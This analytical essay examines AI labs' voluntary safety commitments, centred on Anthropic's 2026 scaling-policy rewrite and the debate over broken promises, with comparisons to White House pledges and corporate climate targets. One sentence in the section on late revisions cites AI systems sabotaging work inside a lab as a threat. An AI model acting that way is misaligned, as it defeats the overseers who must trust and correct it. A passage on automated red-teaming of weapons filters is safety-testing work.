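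The absence of pauses is just as hard to interpret. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, had predicted a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and by April 2026 it stood at about zero, according to Mowshowitz. Critics can take this as proof that the rule was empty, but a successful forcing function would also produce no pauses, because the safeguards would be ready on time. That explanation fits the ASL-3 protections fairly well but not the next level, since Anthropic removed the rule when it had no plausible way of having the security ready.

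Most of the witnesses are insiders too. Karnofsky spent much of his time on Anthropic's policy, so he has a motive to believe the work mattered. His testimony is more credible because he was arguing for replacing the policy when he gave it and admits doubts about what it achieved. OpenAI's account of August deserves more caution. A company can easily describe any precaution as something its framework required, and OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the break-in when it announced the new controls. Forlini pointed out that this made it difficult to judge whether the controls were adequate.

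### Why the target has to be within reach

Karnofsky does have one useful comparison from within Anthropic. After the company met the ASL-3 standard, it began preparing for the next level, which people understood to mean protection against state-backed hackers, and the urgency disappeared. The goals seemed daunting and abstract, and the company had to choose between long-shot projects that would probably waste resources and gradual improvements that would not be enough. The company and the policy were the same as before, but hard work no longer seemed likely to determine whether it succeeded.

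He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares it to running five kilometers, where he gets a better time by trying to beat his own record than by trying to beat the world record.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a lab counts the embarrassment of missing a public target as a loss of 10 units, and the effort of a major safety project as a loss of 3. If the project raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 percent, it prevents a loss of 4 units on average and is worth doing. If the target is so hard that the project only raises the chance from 1 to 5 percent, it prevents a loss of 0.4 units on average, and the lab does better to skip it. The same is true if the target is so easy that the project only raises the chance from 95 to 99 percent.

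The penalty would have to exceed 75 units to make the lab try harder at the nearly impossible target. A penalty that large would also give the lab a much stronger reason to redefine the target or to decide that its model has not reached the threshold.

A lab that bases its goals on what it can achieve may meet every one and still be unsafe. METR's original approach was to start with the danger and work out what protection would be enough. Anthropic tries to separate what safety requires from what it can achieve by publishing recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans. Mowshowitz worried that the company had lost something important when it no longer faced the prospect of having to stop.

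The people who decide what is achievable may also prefer an easy target. When Anthropic wrote its Roadmap, it asked the staff needed for each goal whether they thought the goal was doable. Karnofsky hopes that embarrassment, annoyed executives and poor performance reviews will provide enough pressure without the threat of a pause. The new policy says the company will try to avoid making a goal less ambitious simply because the company couldn't carry it out.

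The goal on Claude's training that Anthropic retired in October 2026 was an early test of this view. Anthropic dropped a data check that had found nothing new, which looks like ordinary iteration. It also did less stress-testing than it had intended, which looks more like a failure to carry out the plan, and the risk of embarrassment was not enough to prevent it.

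## The view that a broken promise must cost a lab its credibility

The risk of embarrassment can motivate a company to keep a commitment only if people think less of the company when it backs out. Some of Anthropic's critics say people should think less of it, even when it has good reasons. They made this case most fully after February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped the promise to pause.

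### What Anthropic changed

Under the earlier editions, Anthropic had to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. In the third edition, Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hadn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

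The company kept much of the old policy. It still promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against novices seeking chemical or biological weapons. It also kept the executive in charge of the policy, the process for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a roughly annual outside check on whether it follows its own procedures. The main additions were the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, which staff with ordinary clearance can read without redactions.

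In an appendix, Anthropic also makes a narrower promise to delay models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold its own back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and Anthropic hasn't matched their safety measures. But a clear lead is hard to get when the top companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to judge what its rivals are doing.

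Most news coverage treated the rewrite as a retreat. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz quotes Billy Perrigo's report in TIME that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy" and the Wall Street Journal headline "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". He thought the Journal's version left a lot out but wasn't wrong. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a trend of AI companies weakening their commitments as the profits at stake grew. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he didn't think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

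Some of the coverage made the old promise sound firmer than it was. TIME reported that Anthropic had committed in 2023 never to train a system unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, but the policy required compliance with listed procedures and contained an escape clause. GigaLaw's *Anthropic, Facing Competition, Scales Back Safety Commitment*, a two-sentence digest, said that Anthropic "previously paused development work" on models it could classify as dangerous. Anthropic had promised to pause in such cases, but it had never had to do so under the policy.

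### Whether the old text was a promise

In the 2023 edition of its policy, Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of new models if its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. When someone complained online that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger quoted the commitment, called the conditions "very clear" and dismissed the complaint as lazy.

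Habryka says he had been pressing Anthropic employees about an earlier understanding that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and that they offered the policy as a firmer promise. By his account, employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his crew bind him so that he couldn't steer toward the Sirens. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

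Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy showed where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That fairly describes the complaint he was answering. But Habryka replied that the text never included the most important condition, which was that Anthropic would pause only if its leaders still thought pausing was a good idea when the time came, and would otherwise change the policy.

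In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that the text always warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic couldn't back out of its commitments, and he holds the company responsible for that.

Anthropic's warning about other developers became much broader. Williams and Freund explain that it was an emergency clause in 2023, but from October 2024 any careless competitor could trigger it, as long as the competitor's actions posed a serious risk to the world. If that happened, Anthropic "might lower its Required Safeguards", on the grounds that it would be adding little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and put significant effort into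 persuading the US government to regulate.

Someone who took a job at Anthropic in late 2023 has a better claim to have been misled than someone who joined in 2025. In late 2023, the only exception in the policy was the emergency clause. By 2025, a new employee could have learned from the policy that the company might no longer be bound by its promise if a rival was careless.

Even the broader clause doesn't cover what Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic didn't say that a rival had triggered the clause, and Mowshowitz objects that the company is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first. The second edition required Anthropic to hold back unless a competitor was behaving recklessly. The third lets it go ahead unless it has good evidence that it is well in front or that its competitors are all being careful. Anthropic often won't know what its rivals are doing, and in those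 cases it can now proceed where it previously had to wait.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic and prefers the new policy, takes a position between the two sides. He says no edition of the policy was clear about what "commitment" meant or what breaking one would involve. But he also says the first edition, and what many employees said about it in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment that deserves criticism and includes himself among those who acted poorly. His admission counts for more than most testimony in this dispute because it goes against his interest. It suggests that Anthropic kept the right to withdraw its promise, and that its staff often repeated the promise without mentioning that right.

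### The argument from reliance

Critics argue that Anthropic led people to expect it would pause if its safeguards weren't ready, and that it gained when people acted on that expectation. In their view, a company that withdraws a promise after benefiting from it owes something to the people who relied on it, even if withdrawing the promise was the right decision.

Some evidence suggests that people relied on the promise, though nobody seems to have counted how many. In the exchange with Karnofsky, Aysja said that many people had made career decisions based on it. Mowshowitz describes a wider bargain in which people who feared advanced AI accepted that Anthropic would build it for now, because the company would have to stop if it couldn't meet its own conditions. Karnofsky was surprised by how few specific examples critics gave of who had promised what and who had planned around it, and he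 couldn't recall coming across such a case himself.

The evidence that Anthropic gained from its commitments is somewhat better. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI risk, told Thomas that staff had used them to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary rules when governments might have considered stricter ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the point about regulation and said the aim was to show that such rules worked so that governments would adopt them. Amodei also said that some recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, but he didn't say how many had the promise to pause in mind.

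Anthropic's defenders find it hardest to accept the last step of the argument, that these gains mean the company should lose credibility for breaking its promise. Someone remarked online that critics of the rewrite tended to talk about broken duties while its supporters talked about good consequences. Habryka answered, "I think both are right!" He thought Anthropic was correct to abandon the old policy, because it was unworkable and Anthropic should never have published it. But he also thought people who break promises should be held accountable. Although he wants Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a pause, he didn't want it to stop because of this policy. Stopping for that reason would look as if the company had sabotaged itself with a careless promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

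Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody wants Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it once said it would, and he thanks the company for announcing the change in advance. But he adds that being right about the change "does not excuse you from its consequences".

Penalizing a lab for breaking a promise, even when breaking it was the correct decision, gives the lab a reason to keep its promises when the burden is modest. The lab can still break a promise when the burden becomes very large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab loses 5 units of trust by breaking a promise. It will keep the promise if the burden of keeping it is equivalent to 3 units and break it if the burden is equivalent to 20. If outsiders waive the penalty whenever the lab offers a plausible reason, the lab will break the promise in both cases, provided it can think of one, and people should expect it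 to treat its next promise the same way.

The example also shows a weakness in the argument. The lab compares the penalty for breaking a promise with the burden of keeping it, and that burden may have little to do with what is good for the public. The lab might keep promises that are easy to keep even if they are useless, and break a valuable one because it is hard to keep. Political scientists have run experiments on whether audiences excuse leaders who back down for good reasons, but an audience can only do that if it can recognize a good reason.

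The penalty also falls on the company that made the strongest promises. One reader of Mowshowitz's post lost all faith in Anthropic's public statements because of the rewrite, but was distressed that people criticized Anthropic more harshly than OpenAI, which the reader thought had never taken safety seriously. Under the reliance argument, a company that never won anyone's trust has less to make up for. That may be fair, but it gives other companies a reason to promise less.

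### Judging the new rule on its merits

Karnofsky would rather people judged the new policy on its merits, because he thinks the old rule was distorting Anthropic's view of its own models. He also rejects the idea that people had reason to expect only small revisions to the policy. Other projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and he says he would never have agreed to a policy in which only the details could change.

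Some critics feared that regulators would conclude from the rewrite that companies won't hold back on their own. He replies that this was already true, and that he saw little value in continuing to accept the old policy's drawbacks to keep regulators from noticing.

Mowshowitz thinks Karnofsky misunderstands the purpose of the anger. Courts don't enforce a voluntary promise, so the only enforcement is people's anger when a company breaks it. If the company treats that anger as another reason to make fewer promises, it removes the enforcement as well as the promises.

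Mowshowitz tried to judge the broken promise and the new policy separately. He devoted one post to the broken commitments and a second, also called *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, to evaluating the new text. But he began the second by saying that he would normally pay closer attention to the exact wording, and that it mattered less here because Anthropic could change it at any time. A safety policy consists largely of statements about what a company will do later, so its merits depend partly on whether the company follows through. An improved rule that Anthropic might drop next year could be worth less than a clumsier one it would keep.

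Anthropic's loss of credibility has led some critics to object when its plans are called commitments. When Thomas praised the company for being "committed" to covering more of its internal models in future risk assessments, Habryka asked people not to start using that word again so soon and suggested "intending". Thomas offered "committed to under this policy", which Mowshowitz also rejected. Habryka argued that if Anthropic failed to do it, he could no longer accuse the company of breaking a commitment, because someone would point him to Karnofsky's post.

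The same doubt now applies to more important statements. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders could check the company's conduct against a condition published in the 2023 policy, but this new statement depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. People who relied on the old promise have reason to give the new statement less weight.

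Anthropic can win back some trust by doing what it says it will. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants combined in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. Anthropic reported that it had met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. A record like this could make its next goal more believable, although Anthropic graded the result itself and the goal required no commercial sacrifice on the scale of a pause.

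### Why late changes look worse

People also judge a revision by its timing. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

In the changelog, Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, so the risk of employee theft added little to the risk of weapons misuse. For the threshold on automated AI research, it said the main danger was AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require theft. These arguments might have persuaded more people if Anthropic had made them a year earlier. By May 2025, it had a model ready to release and knew which requirements it would struggle to meet.

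A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the date of a revision can matter. Suppose that half of the revisions that loosen a rule in the year before it takes effect reflect something the company has learned, and half are attempts to avoid a requirement it can't meet. If companies learn at a steady pace, about one in twelve of the honest revisions will come in the final month. Companies trying to avoid a requirement have more reason to wait and see whether they can meet it, so suppose half of their revisions come in that month. The probability that a revision is an attempt to avoid the rule is then about 86 percent if it was made in the final month and about 35 percent if it was made earlier in the year.

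But companies may not learn at a steady pace. Staff often discover what a rule requires only when they try to carry it out, and Karnofsky's report that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the ASL-3 standard is consistent with this. If a third of honest revisions also come in the last month, the probability of avoidance falls from 86 to 60 percent. A late change then still looks worse than an early one, but it is much weaker evidence of bad faith. A company can help its case by publishing the disagreement when it first arises, so that people don't first hear of it when the company announces the solution.

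By this standard, the February 2026 rewrite was fairly early. Anthropic hadn't declared that any model had crossed a threshold that would have forced a pause, and Mowshowitz gave the company credit for changing the policy openly rather than quietly just before a release. But the rewrite was less early than it looked, because under nine months later Anthropic told investors it had determined that its automated-research threshold was met. That threshold closely resembles the one for which the old policy would have required the hardest safeguards.

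Outsiders also learned about the change long after insiders began to discuss it. Ó hÉigeartaigh asked when the company had decided that its commitments depended on favorable conditions, and Thomas said there had been no single moment. Staff could read early discussion of something like the new policy by January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for it that February. In March, Anthropic published an edition that added thresholds and kept the promise to pause. Anyone who chose a job that spring because of the policy could not have known that people inside the company were already arguing for its replacement.

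A company can't publish every internal debate, and Karnofsky might have lost this one. Mowshowitz says the board approved the changes only shortly before they came out. Still, if a company owes people something because they relied on its promise, it owes them more the longer it has serious doubts about the promise and lets them keep relying on it.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's answer

By October 2026, critics were treating the rewrite as part of a longer record. That month Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the main bill already before Congress and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

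Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the company had said since 2024 that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft bill's wording on state law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that the draft was not a very strong standard, so Anthropic's earlier position became evidence against it.

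Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, then published a list of nine things that made him ask what kind of company Anthropic was, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces. Four concern the AI race, including deals for $500 billion worth of computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Two concern the company's policies: the February rewrite and the separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Calvin said contained no binding rules on how Anthropic uses its models internally. The other three are the draft bill, a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, about its models' hacking incidents, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

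In reply, Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and said that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size didn't face harsh criticism almost every day. He then listed things Anthropic had done in the past year that he said had hurt it commercially and far outweighed Calvin's examples. They included its support for California's SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, its strong biological safeguards and its public clash with the Department of War. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, highlighted two others, holding back the Mythos model for four months and turning away companies under Chinese control.

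According to Mowshowitz, Amodei regarded the spending and research items as ordinary business that predated his call for companies to slow down. He defended both policy documents as necessary for flexibility. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better and took responsibility for them, though he seemed to think a company making the right trade-offs would still make some mistakes. Mowshowitz accepted that the costs on Amodei's list were substantial, but suspected that other considerations had forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

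Amodei conceded mistakes in how Anthropic had spoken and lobbied, but not in its decision to drop the promise to pause. His list is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its promises, because most of the items were decisions it made at the time rather than promises it had made years before. The biological safeguards are the clearest exception, since the old policy had required them.

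Mowshowitz had drawn a similar distinction in April, after Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War. He wrote that he had much more hope for a lab taking a particular stand now than for a lab saying it would take one later.

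## The view that commitments cost too little to matter

Fear of a penalty can push a lab to hide a problem or to fix it, but sceptics think there is usually no penalty to fear. They argue that a lab can promise freely because it can drop a promise once it becomes hard to keep, and few people will notice or do much about it.

### Why promises may be cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and isn't bound by it. Cheap talk can still be informative when the speaker and the listener want the same thing. When they don't, a careless company can make the same promise as a careful one, so listeners learn little from it. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* applied this idea to Anthropic's old policy, arguing that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

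Competition gives companies a reason to use that freedom. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Training a leading model costs billions of dollars, and Hermle and Leicht expected investors and suppliers of computing power to reject safety promises that cut into returns. They argued that even a company that sincerely cared about safety would have to act like the others to keep its funding.

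Jared Kaplan gave a similar explanation for Anthropic's rewrite, telling TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The argument fits less well with Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay a major training run by six weeks while it was also addressing prospective investors, though perhaps investors will tolerate a delay of that length.

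Sceptics also doubt that outsiders can hold a lab to its word. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts a company as accountable only if outsiders can see what it does and a competent body can require a justification and impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers the labs' voluntary commitments the weakest in design.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether a company had kept them. A company that copied the best practices of all its peers would score 54 percent, three times the current median.

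Reputational damage may also be a weak penalty for a company that few people trust, because people who never believed a promise have no trust to lose when the company breaks it. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, wrote that few people really trust the AI industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it.

### Yudkowsky's rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, takes the bluntest position. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces what he wrote after the February 2026 rewrite. As far as he could recall, AI companies had broken every promise to take a costly precaution in the future, and had done so "as soon as the bill comes due". He said he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever believed in Anthropic's policy at all. He asked only that people update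 their beliefs so that they would not always be surprised in the same direction.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception. Demis Hassabis turned down higher offers for DeepMind to sell it to Google with the promise of an ethics board. By Yudkowsky's account, Hassabis kept his side of the deal and Google broke its promises about the board.

Yudkowsky also has a rule of counting only final outcomes, so he doesn't treat a promise that hasn't yet come due, or an arguable sign of hope, as evidence against his cynicism. This rule is sensible if promises are easy to make, since a new one then shows very little. But it also makes his view harder to disprove, because a company may still break any promise that remains in force.

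Readers argued over whether Yudkowsky had predicted this. In the comments on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader looked for a place where he had called the policy empty in advance and found none. Habryka replied that Yudkowsky had clearly made predictions of this kind in 2024 at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers, during a long conversation with Anthropic staff with perhaps thirty people in the room. The reader agreed that those people should give Yudkowsky credit, but pointed out that nobody else could check his wording or how confident he had been.

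His rule looks too strong for at least one case, the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025. The company also loosened the matching security standard that month, so a sceptic could say it only partly kept its promise. A narrower rule fits the record better. Labs will sometimes keep a moderately burdensome commitment, but Anthropic changed its policy before it had to keep the most burdensome one, a pause that might have lasted years.

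### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best systematic evidence on whether AI companies keep their promises. It scores all sixteen companies that signed the eight commitments between July 2023 and July 2024, using 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. One indicator is whether a company limits access to model weights to people whose jobs require it.

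The researchers used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company received a point for an indicator if its documents showed that it had met it, and zero otherwise, including when the search found nothing. Two researchers scored every company separately. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The companies' average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13 percent. Companies that signed in the first round averaged 69 percent, and those that signed in the second averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already fit the first group's ordinary business better. If so, the high scores are weak evidence that the promises changed anything.

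| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information on risks | 53% |
| Test models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 23% |

The top score is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The score for protecting model weights is uncertain because Wang and colleagues report it as 17 percent in their abstract and 23 percent in their results. The lower figure matches giving Palantir no points, and the higher figure matches giving it full marks. Weight protection ranks last either way, and at least ten companies scored zero on it.

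The individual indicators support the sceptics' view better than the averages do. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which they would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every kind of risk named in the commitments, and only they had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. This is roughly what one would expect if companies keep promises mainly when it is good for business.

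But a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Except in the pledge on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and they have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some of the pledges also made little sense for companies that mostly don't develop models. The scoring was also sometimes generous. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

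Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the commitments. Nobody set up a way to monitor whether companies carried them out or to inform the public. So for more than a year, a company that did nothing could look the same as one that worked hard in private, and neither had much reason to fear consequences.

### Four pledges that slipped

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to that share. Leike complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power, and soon joined Anthropic. When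 US senators asked that summer whether OpenAI would honor the pledge, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would devote at least 20 percent of its computing power to safety efforts across the whole company. That promise is much easier to keep, because much ordinary work can count as safety. Investors still valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October.

Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months. It missed the May deadline, as the watchdog group the Midas Project pointed out, and published the finished framework in August. In July, while the framework was overdue, the US Department of Defense awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

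Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety tests. It had promised at the White House and in Seoul to report publicly on both. Google explained that the release was experimental. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In August, sixty UK lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was fulfilling them, and the letter had no legal force.

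The fourth pledge, which several companies made in the Seoul commitments, was to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November 2025 that eight of the twenty companies that had signed by then still had no framework, including all three Chinese signatories. The commitments set no penalty for missing the date. A legal duty may change this, and *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI had failed to publish promised risk assessments.

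People noticed all four of these failures, so the sceptics' complaint that lapses go unseen doesn't apply to them, but the consequences were small. OpenAI probably suffered the most because it lost a senior researcher, Leike, to a rival, although he also had wider disagreements with the company. Google and xAI published the missing documents after people complained, which suggests that criticism can get a company to finish paperwork, but it didn't get the superalignment team its promised computing power.

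These cases can't show how often lapses go unnoticed, because such a list would leave out any promise that everyone forgot. Finding out requires starting with the promises and checking what happened to each one.

### What happened to climate targets due in 2020

Researchers have done this for corporate climate targets. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. Of these, 633 (61 percent) met their targets, 88 (8 percent) missed them, and 320 (31 percent) stopped reporting on them without disclosing the outcome.

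When 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its climate target for that year, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). The airline had two new targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

Some companies replaced their vanished targets with more ambitious ones, so a vanished target isn't always a failed one. On average, companies whose targets disappeared had cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. But of the vanished targets whose results the researchers could work out from a company's own emissions figures, 63 percent would have been missed.

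Journalists covered 3 of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. Jiang and colleagues found no significant change after a failure in share prices, the tone of environmental news about the company, shareholder proposals or environmental scores from rating agencies. They checked whether investors had already reacted to earlier progress reports, or had excused companies because of the pandemic or because their targets were ambitious, but none of these explained the lack of reaction. Announcing a target, however, had improved news coverage and environmental scores, though not share prices.

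These results show how a company can benefit from a promise it doesn't mean. Journalists covered about 3.4 percent of the failures. Suppose that a company loses 30 units of goodwill when its failure is covered and gains 2 when it announces a target. Failing then loses it only about 1 unit on average, so it gains goodwill overall by promising and doing nothing. Jiang and colleagues found that companies setting targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, as one would expect if others had learned this.

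The study also poses a problem for the sceptics, because companies should have no reason to conceal a missed target if missing it carries almost no penalty. Yet all twelve companies that issued press releases about their results announced successes. Of the 78 companies that missed their targets and whose sustainability reports the researchers found, only 26 acknowledged the failure. All three companies that journalists covered were among those 26, so about 12 percent of the companies that admitted failing got bad press, and none of those that kept quiet did. That penalty is small, but it can still encourage companies to hide a failure if hiding it is easy enough.

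When the press did cover a missed target, the consequences weren't always small. After headlines reported that Kraft Heinz and FedEx had missed targets, their shares did about 6 and 4 percent worse than expected, respectively, over roughly two weeks. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two cases aren't enough to establish that the articles caused this, but companies in countries with a freer press were also less likely to miss a target or let it disappear.

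Only a dozen or so AI labs are important, and bloggers, watchdogs and former employees read their policies line by line. A lab's lapse is therefore much more likely to come to light than a food company's missed emissions target. But outsiders often can't tell whether a lab has met a vague safety commitment, which is harder to check than a target measured in tonnes.

### The reaction to Anthropic's rewrite

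Sceptics have to explain why people reacted so strongly when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and why critics were still bringing it up eight months later.

It is much less clear that the reaction did Anthropic significant harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, gave Anthropic a C+ in July, the same grade as in the winter before the rewrite. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic still ranked first, and Meta rose from sixth place to fourth.

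A panel with serious worries about advanced AI criticized the retreat but left Anthropic's overall grade unchanged. This is at most weak support for the sceptics, because the grade covers 37 indicators, only four of them about safety frameworks, and a modest fall in the score might not change the letter grade. The grade also doesn't measure whether the retreat affected the decisions of customers or job applicants.

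Anthropic's own conduct is harder to reconcile with the idea that breaking a promise carries no penalty. If the company had expected none, it could have left the old text alone and ignored it when it applied. Instead it spent a year rewriting the text and accepted the bad headlines. A sceptic can reply that Anthropic was willing to accept a week of bad headlines but not a pause. That is probably true, but it is a weaker claim than that there was no penalty at all.

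### Whether only safety-minded companies pay

The penalty may fall mostly on companies that have built their identity on safety. Anthropic attracts recruits and allies partly by saying it is more careful than its rivals, so breaking a safety promise damages a reputation it relies on. Musk's xAI has much less of a reputation for safety to lose, which may be why its missed deadline caused so little trouble.

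Companies' willingness to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey fits this idea. Five of the nine companies completed it, and the four that didn't (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) had the lowest scores on the institute's index. They may not care what the panel that grades them thinks. But the panel used the survey answers in its grading, so not responding could have lowered their scores. Mistral also objects that the index penalizes companies that release their models openly.

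Another, simpler explanation for the difference in reaction is that Anthropic's promise was unusually explicit and its staff had repeated it for years, so weakening it was a bigger reversal. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar retreats at companies with different reputations, and they could start with the four companies that weakened their pause commitments. Raters who didn't know which company was involved could judge how firm each promise had been and how much of it the company gave up. Researchers could then count the news stories about each change and compare that count with the company's usual coverage, since Anthropic and OpenAI attract press attention anyway.

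Figures on recruitment, resignations, contract renewals and fundraising terms would show whether public criticism had harmed a company, which news stories alone would not. Suppose that 80 percent of the people offered jobs at Anthropic accepted before it rewrote its safety commitments and 70 percent accepted afterwards, while acceptances at other labs fell from 60 to 56 percent over the same months. About 4 points of Anthropic's 10-point fall would reflect the wider job market, leaving 6 points that the rewrite might explain.

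Sales to government would be a poor measure, because Anthropic's clash with the Department of War came at around the same time. Whether safety researchers accept Anthropic's job offers would be a better one, because they are the people most likely to have relied on the promise. If they accepted as readily as before, the sceptics would have a strong case even for the company with the most to lose.

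## Whether an earlier promise makes the same failure look worse

The hypocrisy penalty is the extra blame an actor receives for a failure because it had publicly claimed a higher standard. If labs that break promises face no such penalty, the sceptics are right that a lab risks little by promising. The other views all depend on some penalty existing. To measure it, researchers have to compare reactions to the same failure with and without an earlier promise, among people who know equally well what happened. Otherwise they might only be measuring how much a promise helps people notice the failure.

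An earlier promise could add to the blame for a failure in different ways, and the lab's best response depends on which one is happening. If people are simply more disappointed because the promise raised their expectations, the lab has to promise less. If the promise leads them to see a mistake as dishonesty, the lab can try to show that the mistake was honest. If it makes the lab's earlier virtue look like false advertising, the lab should have admitted its weaknesses when it made the promise.

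Psychologists have repeatedly found in experiments that people judging short invented stories condemn the same misdeed more harshly when it contradicts values the wrongdoer had endorsed. But most of those stories are about individuals, and the experiments don't measure how much a company would suffer.

### Disappointed expectations

People especially dislike being harmed by something that was supposed to protect them, a reaction researchers call betrayal aversion. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that people often make moral judgments by rules of thumb. *Betrayal aversion is reasonable* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2005) accepted this in general but defended the reaction to betrayal. One possible defense is that people who trust a protector stop protecting themselves. A government that believes a lab is testing its models thoroughly may not pay for its own tests, leaving it worse off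 after a failure than if the lab had said nothing.

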